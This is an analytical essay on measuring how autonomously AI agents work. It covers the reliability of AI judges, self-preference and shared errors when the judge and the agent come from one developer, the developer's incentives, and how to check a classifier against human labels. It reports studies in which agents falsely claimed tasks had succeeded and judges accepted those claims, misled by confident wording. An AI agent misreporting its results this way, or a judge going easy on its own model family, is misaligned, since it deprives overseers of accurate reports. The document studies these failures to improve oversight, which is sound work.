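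WebJudge reached 84% with the same model by working in three stages. It lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and then judges the run without reading the agent's final answer. The two older judges' agreement with people fell sharply as runs got longer, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

Showing the judge everything can make it less reliable. At roughly equal cost, Wang and colleagues got 91% accuracy from 16 fairly sharp screenshots per run and 87% from 192 blurry ones. Lù and colleagues found that a judge given both a screenshot and a text description of the final page was less precise than one given the screenshot alone, but only by about 2 percentage points.

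AI judges also have trouble with long records in coding. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with the majority vote of three people on 200 cases of coding agents' work. The judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had left its working environment intact. They did worse at judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

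Interventions may be easier to find because most begin with a message from the user. A company could extract each message, show the judge the steps just before and after it, and ask which row of the codebook applies. The later steps matter because a message like "are you sure?" counts as help only if it changes the result. This method would miss a user who fixes a line of code in another window. To detect such edits, the judge needs the repository (the project's stored files and their history) or the logs, along with a record of which changes the agent made.

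### Why a judge may accept a false claim of success

An agent's last message usually states the outcome, and a classifier may treat that statement as evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that the system's actual state contradicts. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way, but the database contains no refund.

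Advani studied 9,876 customer-service runs by agents from eight model families. Software had checked the final state of the database in these runs. Of the 1,730 failures, 36% were false successes. The share was 76% in a second set of runs by coding agents, but that figure covers only older models and only failures in which the agent explicitly reported a result.

Advani then tested whether five AI judges could tell false successes from real ones in the customer-service runs. The judges were scored by the probability that they would rate a randomly chosen false success as more doubtful than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the best combination of judge and prompt scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full requirements of the task didn't produce a higher score. Removing the agent's last message helped four of the five judges, mostly only a little, and made the other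 slightly worse.

The judges also rated failures lower when the agent admitted them than when it presented them as successes, so confident wording evidently influenced them. The coding agents in the second set wrote no closing message, and the judges treated long sequences of actions as a sign of completion. Lù and colleagues describe a similar case in which a web agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning.

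The transcripts contained the information needed to do better. A simple statistical program that Advani trained on word patterns scored about 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the program caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. However, half of the program's flags were false alarms. Its score also fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. A company would therefore need to train such a program on its own labelled examples.

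This is a small workshop study with judge models from 2024 and 2025, and later, stricter judges may be harder to mislead. The problem still matters for autonomy figures because a user who believes a false claim has no reason to step in. If the judge also accepts the claim, the task is counted as a success without human help.

### Whether the judge can run checks

A judge that can open files and run tests does not have to rely on what the agent wrote. OpenAI calls its classifier "agentic", which suggests that it may be able to do some of this. However, such a judge may treat passing the tests as proof that the work was acceptable.

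METR (2026) measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to score agents on real programming problems. Four maintainers of three software projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without being told who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. The same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and METR based the adjustment on this result.

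Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not solve the original problem or broke other parts of the software. METR doesn't regard the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

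A smaller study suggests how much human work can remain after an agent's code passes its tests. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of attempts at 18 programming tasks. METR reviewed 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and found none ready to use. It estimated that the four would need an average of 26 minutes of repairs, compared with the average of 1.3 hours a person took to do one of the tasks from scratch. The estimate is rough and the sample tiny, but a transcript that ends with passing tests would not include any of this repair work.

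Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that the tests in open-source projects can be too strict for measuring AI models, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. The fixed scripts that score web benchmarks have the same weakness. In one task that Lù and colleagues examined, an agent correctly answered in a full sentence that the closest national park was Acadia, but the script marked it wrong because it accepted only the park's name. Overall, these scripts found 56% of the successes that experts recognised. By contrast, METR had maintainers look at failed changes for 27 programming problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution, so how often this error occurs depends heavily on the tests.

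A company should record "passed the tests" and "a person accepted the work" as separate outcomes, and state which one it calls success. If the agent wrote the tests, passing them is weaker evidence, because the tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. The judge also needs the files as they were when the agent finished. METR restored old versions of each project for its review, but the maintainers had to work without the projects' usual automatic checks.

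### One question or several per call

A call is a single request to the judge model, containing the transcript and one or more questions. Asking about success, human time and interventions in one call is cheaper than using separate calls because the judge processes the transcript only once. Combining the questions does not necessarily reduce accuracy on every one. The GPT-4o judge of Lù and colleagues answered three questions per call and was slightly more precise on success than an older GPT-4o judge that answered one.

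However, a judge's accuracy on one question is weak evidence of its accuracy on others, so good results on success don't show that it can recognise interventions. A version of the same judge that used the smaller GPT-4o mini had a precision of 62% on success but 7% on whether the agent had caused unwanted side effects, which means about 13 out of 14 of its side-effect warnings were wrong.

Rules in the same prompt can also affect one another. At Princeton University, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six judge models on 500 conversations between users and AI systems for their paper *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. Each judge checked 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behaviour, both individually and as a full set, and the researchers averaged the results over five repetitions.

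Depending on the model, the verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules changed by a statistically significant amount. In nearly all of these cases, the judge found fewer violations of a rule when it was given the other rules too. In one example from Liao and colleagues, an AI system told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when it was given the full set.

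The researchers also compared each judge's overall verdict on a set of rules with its separate verdicts on the same rules. The overall and separate verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the set had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had 57. Some of this increase would occur without any leniency, because one false alarm among the separate verdicts is enough to create a conflict. If each separate check had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 57 checks would produce at least one in 68% of conversations. The rule-by-rule comparison avoids this problem and is the stronger evidence.

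Liao and colleagues did not test prompts that ask about success, time and interventions, so applying their finding to autonomy figures is an inference. But a codebook resembles their rules, since the judge has to decide whether each row applies to a transcript. If the same leniency occurs, a judge that answers all the questions in one call will find fewer failures and interventions than one that answers each question separately. Both changes would make agents look more independent.

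The inference might not hold. The codebook in the previous section has 13 rows, not 57, and estimating how long a task would take a person is different from finding violations. An agent's transcript is also far longer than most chatbot conversations. And the study had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so the separate verdicts may sometimes have been too strict.

A company can test this by labelling 200 transcripts both ways and having people read the ones where the labels differ. Telling the judge to go through the rules one at a time is not a dependable substitute, because it made three of the six models more consistent and two less so. Stating which rule takes priority seems more promising. Liao and colleagues used an AI system to rewrite the rules, and the two versions they selected both stated priorities. These versions removed the conflict in about a fifth of conversations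 and introduced a new one in 4%. A codebook could specify what to do when a user supplies a password and corrects an error in the same message.

### Whether the judge may abstain

A judge that has to answer yes or no must guess when the transcript doesn't show what happened. A lenient judge tends to guess "success" and a strict one "failure". Letting the judge abstain avoids these guesses but leaves some tasks without a label.

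The unlabelled tasks are unlikely to be typical. Long sessions in which the user changes direction several times are hard to label, and they give people more chances to help. Leaving them out could therefore lower the measured intervention rate. Having people label a sample of these tasks would show how different they are. Tests of judges can also leave out hard cases. *To Jev or Not to Jev* excluded cases that the experts had marked "unsure", so its precision and recall apply only to clearer cases.

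The judge's confidence ratings may not identify the doubtful cases. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges that look for faults in agents' runs. One judge used a small model to examine each run step by step, and it reported a fault in every fault-free run. It gave only four different confidence values, and 89% of its ratings were 0.90. A larger model doing the same job reported no faults in the fault-free runs. A rule based on the transcript is easier to check than a confidence rating. For example, the judge could abstain whenever the transcript contains neither a test result nor a reaction from the user.

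If the judge returns a probability, the company also has to choose a cut-off. Kev-4B's low precision came from counting every run with a probability of at least 0.5 as a success. A higher cut-off would usually raise precision and lower recall. The company should fix the cut-off before it calculates the autonomy figure, so that it can't choose the one that gives the result it prefers.

### One judge or several

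Using several judges, or running the same judge several times, reduces random error, the part that changes when the same judge rereads the same transcript. Systematic error stays the same each time because it comes from the judge's biases, the prompt or missing evidence.

Taking the majority label from several readings of a transcript helps only if the judge usually labels that transcript correctly. If the judge mislabels a transcript in 20% of readings, the majority of five readings will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if it mislabels a transcript in 80% of readings, perhaps because the user's correction looks like a new request, the majority will be wrong about 94% of the time.

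Xue and colleagues ran the GPT-4o version of WebJudge three times on the same agent runs. Each agent's estimated success rate varied little, with an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Yet the estimates were higher than the human figures for all six agents, by between 3 and 11 points. More repetitions would have made the estimates steadier but not much more accurate.

Repeating the same prompt also cannot reveal errors that depend on its wording. Lee (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, measured how consistent judges were both across repeated runs and across rewordings of the prompt, and found that the more accurate judges were not always the more consistent ones. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rulers*, list sensitivity to wording among the recurring failures of AI judges, along with reasoning that cites no checkable evidence. A company should therefore keep the prompt and the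 judge model fixed for the whole series, and have the judge quote the part of the transcript that supports each label. If either the prompt or the model has to change, the company should relabel some older tasks, as it would after changing a rule in the codebook.

Judges based on different models are more useful for finding weak rules. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* used five models to apply 56 rules, adapted from Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, to 5,000 real conversations. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. If a company's judges often disagree about one row of its codebook, that row probably needs rewriting.

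Agreement between judges is weaker evidence that a label is correct when the judges share the same mistakes. All five judges in Advani's study had difficulty recognising false success, even though they came from four developers. Wang and colleagues found a group of runs that nearly every judging method got wrong. Judges from the same model family as the agent may share more of its mistakes or favour its work.

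### How strong the case for AI judges is

People make mistakes too, so an AI judge shouldn't be expected to be perfect. In AgentRewardBench, two experts agreed on 89% of the runs they both labelled, and pairs of annotators in the smartphone study agreed on 88%. The best judge in the smartphone study matched the final human labels 91% of the time, which might suggest that it was as good as a person.

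The judge was probably a little less accurate than a human annotator. If annotators make mistakes independently, 88% agreement between two of them means each is right about 94% of the time. The judge's 91% was also the best result from 30 combinations of method and model, so luck may have raised it slightly. Still, a judge this close to human accuracy is good enough for many purposes, provided its errors aren't all in the same direction.

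AI judges also do well at labelling individual actions. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) had three people check an AI judge's labels on 200 runs, with 15,610 labels in total. On one of its two benchmarks, the judge matched the human labels for 80% to 97% of actions, depending on the annotator and the part of the sample. This supports using a judge to classify what happens in a transcript. It is weaker evidence for relying on a judge's overall verdicts, because all but 50 of the labels concerned the purpose of a single action.

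AI judges don't get tired, and a fixed judge can apply one prompt to every month's transcripts, but they aren't always more consistent than people. *TrustJudge* (2025) found that when Llama-3.1-70B scored answers one at a time and then compared them in pairs, the two results conflicted in 23% of cases. Newer models may do better, but a company should measure consistency by giving the judge some transcripts twice, with small changes in wording.

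The best argument for AI judges is still that they can cover many transcripts, including those of work that has no automated tests. But a larger sample reduces only sampling uncertainty, so a judge that misses half of all corrections will still miss about half of them in 100,000 transcripts.

These studies tested judges on whether agents succeeded, what their actions were for, or whether they broke rules. None measured how often a judge recognises human help in a long session between a researcher and an agent, so a company cannot take the sensitivity and specificity of its intervention label from them.

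## When the judge and the agent come from the same developer

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses Claude to judge how much of the company's research Claude leads. The complaint that Claude is grading itself combines four problems that need different remedies.

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method works better than an old one, but the comparison is unfair because the agent trained longer with the new method. A judge from the same model family (a series of related models from one developer) might mark the task as a success because the report resembles its own writing. This would be self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate output from itself or its model family higher than it deserves. Or the judge might overlook the unequal training times, just as the agent did. Researchers call such errors correlated because the two models tend to go wrong on the same cases.

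If the developer later replaces both the agent and the judge with a new model and the success rate rises, the agent may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. The developer also has an interest in the result, which would remain even if people labelled every transcript, and it chooses the prompt, the definition of help and the publication date.

### Whether judges favour familiar work

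The best-known early evidence of self-preference comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. If GPT-4's summaries were just better than GPT-3.5's, both models should have preferred them to the same extent, and the two models' average preferences for their own summaries would have added up to 100%. The total was higher for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair overrated its own summaries.

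The models could also recognise their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from those of other authors with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further to recognise their own summaries, the models' self-preference rose as their recognition improved. This suggests recognition causes self-preference, although Panickssery and colleagues did not claim to have proved it.

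A judge may also favour its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified. Unjustified preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly.

Even that remainder may not be favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem is often also bad at judging solutions to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases in which a judge's own answer was worse than another model's and measured how strongly the judge still favoured its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an inferior answer from a third model. If the judge favours that answer just as strongly, its preference can't be due to having written the original.

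Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. In a repeat of the news-summary experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured their own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior summaries. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so there was no independent human standard. Some larger models still showed self-preference under this control. On multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers by 19 percentage points more than other models' wrong answers, though the test used only 50 questions.

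A developer's judge and agent may be different models from the same family, so a judge's preference for its own family matters too. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families, making 9,312 judgements in total. Every family received more support from its own judge than from the other three, with gaps ranging from 3.4 percentage points (Llama) to 8.4 (Gemma). The effect remained after the researchers accounted for human ratings of the answers.

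Familiarity may explain part of the judges' preference for text from their own family. On average, the judges assigned roughly twice the probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in that text. When Awuni and colleagues allowed for this difference, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity caused the preference, because some other feature of the text could make it both more predictable and more highly rated.

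These results suggest that self-preference is real but usually modest, and that older studies often overstated it. Its size also depends on the judge and on what the judge is asked. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had judges apply written criteria to answers about health. One small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while the Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family. Bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. A codebook with concrete rules should therefore produce less self-preference than a general question about how independently the agent worked.

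None of these experiments measured whether a judge overlooks human help given to agents from its own family. This could happen if the judge rates the agent's original plan too highly and therefore mistakes a user's correction for a new requirement. The session would then count as unaided even though the agent needed the user's help.

### Mistakes that judge and agent share

A judge with no self-preference can still approve bad work if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic acknowledges that the judge in its index "could make the same kinds of errors as the model it is checking".

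Measuring this overlap requires some care, because two accurate models agree often simply by both being right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, they must both be wrong on 12%, three times the expected share. Their agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that was possible, is:

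(84% − 68%) ÷ (100% − 68%) = 0.5

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this calculation to questions with several possible answers. Its measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

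Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without giving the judges an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them more closely on CAPA. Part of this was deserved, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

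Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, which was how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They found correlated errors in two public collections of multiple-choice results, and again when they had 20 models rate how well the CV matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
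|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models in all three of their datasets. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

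The models in these studies date from early 2025 or before, and most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. An agent's transcript contains more evidence for a judge to use, such as error messages and test results, so a judge may catch a mistake that it would have made itself. But the trend is a reason not to assume that a more capable judge will solve the problem, especially if the agent improves too.

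### Why an outside judge helps less than expected

Using a judge from another developer should reduce self-preference, but it removes only some of the shared mistakes, because models from different developers also make many of the same errors. In the Helm data, two models from the same developer agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different developers. In the HuggingFace data, the difference was about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture added nearly 8 more.

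A panel of judges has the same limitation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. A majority vote of the nine models was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the vote should have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

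The number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel can be estimated from this formula, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges with Kohli's average correlation of 0.39 provide about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous even to people, so a judge's "error" was sometimes a defensible minority view. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a different task, in which judges chose the better of two answers.

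A panel is still useful when a company doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli's panel was more accurate than its average member, which was right about 68% of the time. But the choice of judges can affect a panel's results. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, a panel with one judge from the same family as one of the competing models reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

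Judges on a panel also usually read the same prompt and transcript. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that panels of different models using a shared prompt did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. In an autonomy study, a vague rule in the codebook or a gap in the transcript can mislead every judge in the same way.

### The cross-rating test

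A developer can check for family preference by having judges from different families label the same transcripts. In the hypothetical table below, Judge A and Agent A come from one developer, and Judge B and Agent B come from another. Each percentage is the share of an agent's 500 tasks that a judge marks as successful without human help.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60% | 44% | 52% |
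| Judge B | 52% | 46% | 49% |

Judge A's figure for Agent A, which is from its own family, is 16 percentage points higher than its figure for Agent B. Judge B also gives Agent A the higher figure, so Agent A probably did more without help. The difference between numbers in the same row reflects both the judge's bias and real differences between the agents.

Awuni and colleagues showed how misleading such a comparison can be. When they compared each judge's scores across families, Qwen judges seemed to favour their own family by 16 points and Yi judges not at all, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When they compared different judges' scores for the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each had an advantage of 7.6 points from their own judges.

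In the hypothetical table, the corresponding comparison runs down each column. Agent A receives 8 points more from Judge A than from Judge B, but Judge A's scores are 3 points higher on average, which leaves an advantage of 5 points. Agent B receives 2 points more from Judge B, even though Judge B is generally 3 points stricter, so its advantage is also 5 points. This pattern is an interaction, meaning the effect of changing the judge depends on which agent is being judged. If the judges disagree on about a fifth of the tasks, the margin of error on the 5 points is just under 3 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the advantage.

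The two advantages are always equal in a two-by-two table, so the test can't show which judge caused the interaction. Suppose people read a sample of transcripts and put the true shares at 52% for Agent A and 46% for Agent B. Judge B would be right about both agents, and Judge A would be responsible for the whole interaction. If people instead put Agent A's share at 40%, both judges would have rated it too favorably, and comparing them with each other could not reveal that shared error.

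The agents' tasks should also be similar. If Agent A mostly writes code and Agent B mostly writes reports, an interaction between judge and agent may only mean that Judge A is lenient about code. A developer can run an open-weight judge on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send confidential transcripts to a competitor.

*Play Favorites* (2025) offers another method for studies that already have scores from a third-party judge. The method predicts each judge's score from the third-party score, then estimates how much the judge adds for its own work and for work by other models in its family. The estimate depends on the third-party judge, which may have biases of its own.

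Transcripts with known answers can expose mistakes that a cross-rating test misses. For example, staff could follow a script in 50 sessions, correcting the agent at a set point, and let the agent work alone in another 50. The developer would mix these 100 transcripts with ordinary ones and count how many of the 100 the judge labels correctly. To look for shared mistakes, the developer could collect confirmed errors by its own agents and by agents from other families, matched for difficulty. If the judge misses 40% of the errors by the developer's own agents and 20% of the others, it probably shares some of those agents' weaknesses. The errors should have occurred naturally, because errors that staff invent may be easier to spot.

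The developer should also remove model names from the transcripts. Panickssery and colleagues swapped the model names on summaries from two collections. In one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to favour whichever summary carried their own name, but the other showed no clear effect. Having the judge classify the same sample of transcripts with the names present, removed and swapped would show whether the names affect its classifications. Removing the names can't eliminate self-preference, because a judge may still respond to a familiar style.

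Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judged actions more leniently when those actions appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn. The judge should therefore receive the transcript in a new conversation, in a user message.

### When the judge changes

A developer that always uses its latest model as both agent and judge changes the work being judged and the judge at the same time. A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. Yang and colleagues compared four successive releases of the MiniMax model on four sets of judging tasks, giving each release the same answers to judge. On the tasks that required choosing between two answers, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between successive releases, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

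Two judges with similar accuracy can produce different figures if they make opposite errors, as the GPT-4o and o4-mini versions of WebJudge did. A company that switched from the GPT-4o version to the o4-mini version would have reported a success rate about 12 percentage points lower, with no change in its agents.

The simplest protection is to freeze the judge and its prompt. A developer can keep an old version of its own model running after withdrawing it from sale, but an outside researcher who pays for access may lose the judge when the developer retires it.

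A frozen judge could miss some of the agents' later progress if they become more capable than the judge. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' multiple-choice answers by comparing them with their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge with the wrong answer marks the right one as a mistake. The effect should be smaller when the transcript contains independent evidence, such as test results. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers, so a new agent needs a new check even if the judge stays the same.

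When a developer has to change the judge, it should have the old and new versions label the same sample of tasks. Suppose the old judge marks 120 of 300 earlier tasks (40%) as unaided, and the new judge marks 141 (47%). The 7-point difference comes entirely from the judges, because the work is identical. If the published figure then rises from 40% to 52% in the month of the switch, about 7 of those 12 points may come from the change of judge.

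The individual labels are more informative than the two totals. Suppose the new judge changed 30 labels from "helped" to "unaided" and 9 from "unaided" to "helped". If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand samples. People should read those 39 transcripts, because the new judge may be correcting old mistakes or making new ones. The sample should also include recent tasks, since the two judges may differ more on the work of newer agents.

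### The developer's interest in the result

A developer can gain from either a high or a low autonomy figure. A high one may impress customers and investors and help recruit researchers. But it may also bring safety obligations, if a law or company policy requires stronger precautions once AI does a certain share of the company's research. The same company might therefore prefer a high figure in a product announcement and a low one in a risk report, so readers can't correct for its incentives by always assuming that the true figure is lower.

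Evidence in a risk report deserves as much scrutiny as a sales claim. METR (2026) found that the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and framing of a survey on model use, and said that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also objected that the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. These criticisms of the analysis do not establish that Anthropic's interests influenced it.

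A developer with an interest in the result can affect the published figure without changing any labels. It could try five reasonable prompts and keep the one that produces the most convenient result. It could also choose the definition of help or the denominator that suits it.

Developers also decide whether to publish their results. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. If a company published only when the figure suited it, the series would mislead even if every number in it were accurate.

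Even if the judge comes from another developer, the company can still influence the results because it writes the prompt and selects the transcripts. It can limit this influence by publishing the codebook, prompt, denominator and release dates before it sees any results, and by reporting the figures from every prompt it tried. Outsiders would still need access to the records to confirm that it followed the plan.

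## Checking the classifier against human labels

A company that publishes an intervention rate has to measure its classifier's errors on its own transcripts. It usually does this by having people label a sample of tasks and comparing their labels with the classifier's. The labels used as the standard are called reference labels. Some reference labels come instead from recorded events, such as a log entry showing that a user edited a file.

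### Drawing the sample

A simple random sample can waste most of the readers' time. If people helped with 5% of short tasks, 200 randomly chosen short tasks would include only about 10 with help, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. To avoid this, the company takes a stratified sample, dividing the tasks into groups called strata and picking a fixed number at random from each.

The strata should separate tasks by length and by the classifier's label, so that readers see enough long tasks and enough tasks with each label, "helped" and "unaided".

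If the budget allows, the company should also check the classifier's accuracy separately for each kind of work. In a follow-up to its September post, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A classifier's accuracy may vary just as much between kinds of work. OpenAI also estimated that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Because agents are changing this fast, the company needs to have people label some new tasks each time it publishes the figure.

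The people who write the classifier's prompt also need labelled tasks, to see where the classifier goes wrong, and these should be separate from the test tasks. If they adjust the prompt until it fits the test tasks, the classifier's measured sensitivity will be higher than its sensitivity on new transcripts.

### Labelling the tasks

At least two people who understand the work should label each task separately, using the same codebook as the classifier. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warned in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that automated scores may not always match human judgement, and recommended that subject-matter experts help establish what an appropriate response looks like. The paper is about safety tests, but the same reasons for checking AI graders against experts apply to autonomy figures.

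The labellers should have more evidence than the classifier had. If they read only the transcript, they will miss a fix that the user made in another window, just as the classifier did, and the classifier's wrong label will count as correct. The company can avoid this by giving labellers the files' edit history and asking the user, within a day or two, whether he or she changed anything.

Labellers shouldn't see the classifier's answer or its reasons. In Hindustan Times, software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a controlled study in which crowdworkers did subjective labelling tasks with and without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but they made them more confident and drew their choices towards the model's, an effect called anchoring. When the researchers tested the same model against the labels made with its suggestions, it scored higher than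 it should have. A company that asks its staff to "review" the classifier's labels will therefore overestimate the classifier's accuracy.

Hiding the AI's answer makes long transcripts slow to read. Software can help without suggesting an answer, for example by listing each user message with a link to its place in the transcript.

The company should also decide in advance how to settle disagreements between labellers. A simple rule is to have a third person decide without knowing who gave which label. Tallam suggests finding the cause of each disagreement instead of just taking a vote. If one labeller overlooked a message, the company can correct the label. If the codebook has no rule for the case, the company should add one and recheck the tasks people have already labelled. If the records don't contain the answer, the right label is "cannot tell". The company can then calculate sensitivity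 twice, counting these tasks first as helped and then as unaided. A large difference between the two results would mean that the records contain too little information for a reliable check.

The labels people gave before settling their disagreements are worth keeping because they show how clear the codebook is. Researchers often leave this information out. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long AI-written texts. More than half did not report whether the human reviewers agreed with one another, and fewer than a third explained how disagreements were resolved.

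### Calculating sensitivity and specificity

Suppose a company has 1,000 successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band. The classifier marks 400 as helped and 600 as unaided, and people label 100 from each group.

| Classifier's label | Tasks in the band | Tasks people labelled | Had human help | Estimated helped tasks in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 400 | 100 | 90 | 360 |
| Unaided | 600 | 100 | 20 | 120 |

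The last column scales the results up to the whole band. The classifier identified 360 of the estimated 480 tasks that had human help, so its sensitivity is 75%. It correctly marked 480 of the other 520 as unaided, so its specificity is 92%.

Skipping the scaling step overstates the classifier's sensitivity. People found help in 110 of the 200 tasks they labelled, and the classifier had marked 90 of those "helped", which would give a sensitivity of 82%. This is too high because the sample contains one in four of the tasks the classifier marked "helped" but only one in six of those it marked "unaided", and all the help it missed is in the "unaided" group.

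The company should repeat the calculation for each length band, combining the two classifier labels within the band. The classifier may work well on ten-minute fixes but badly on day-long projects, and a single sensitivity for all tasks could hide that difference.

### How many tasks and how many people

Sensitivity depends only on tasks that had human help, so the number of those tasks determines how precise the estimate is. For a simple random sample of *n* helped tasks and a measured sensitivity *p*, the 95% interval is approximately:

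*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With a sensitivity of 85% measured on 100 helped tasks, the margin is 7 percentage points either way.

| Helped tasks labelled | 95% interval for a measured sensitivity of 85% |
|---|---|
| 25 | 71–99% |
| 50 | 75–95% |
| 100 | 78–92% |
| 400 | 81–89% |
| 1,000 | 83–87% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. The formula fails when the classifier makes no errors in the sample, because the margin then comes out as zero. In that case, 3 divided by the number of tasks is a rough upper limit for the error rate. For example, a classifier that catches all 50 helped tasks in a sample could still miss up to about 6% of helped tasks in general.

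The margin of error is often wider than the table shows. Tasks from the same person are often similar, so a classifier that misreads one of a user's terse corrections will probably misread most of them. If the 100 helped tasks come from 10 people and the classifier's errors on each person's tasks have a correlation of 0.1, the sample gives only as much information as about 53 independent tasks, and the interval widens to 75–95%. The company should therefore limit how many tasks it takes from any one person.

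Sensitivity is harder to estimate when the misses are rare and spread through a large group. Suppose the classifier marks 300 short tasks as helped and 2,700 as unaided. People label 100 of each and find help in 80 of the first group and 4 of the second. Scaled up to all the tasks, these results suggest that the classifier caught 240 helped tasks and missed 108, a sensitivity of 69%. But 4 out of 100 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1.6% to 10%, so the classifier could have missed between 42 and 266 helped tasks, and its sensitivity could be between 47% and 85%. In a case like this, the company should spend most of its labelling effort on the tasks marked "unaided".

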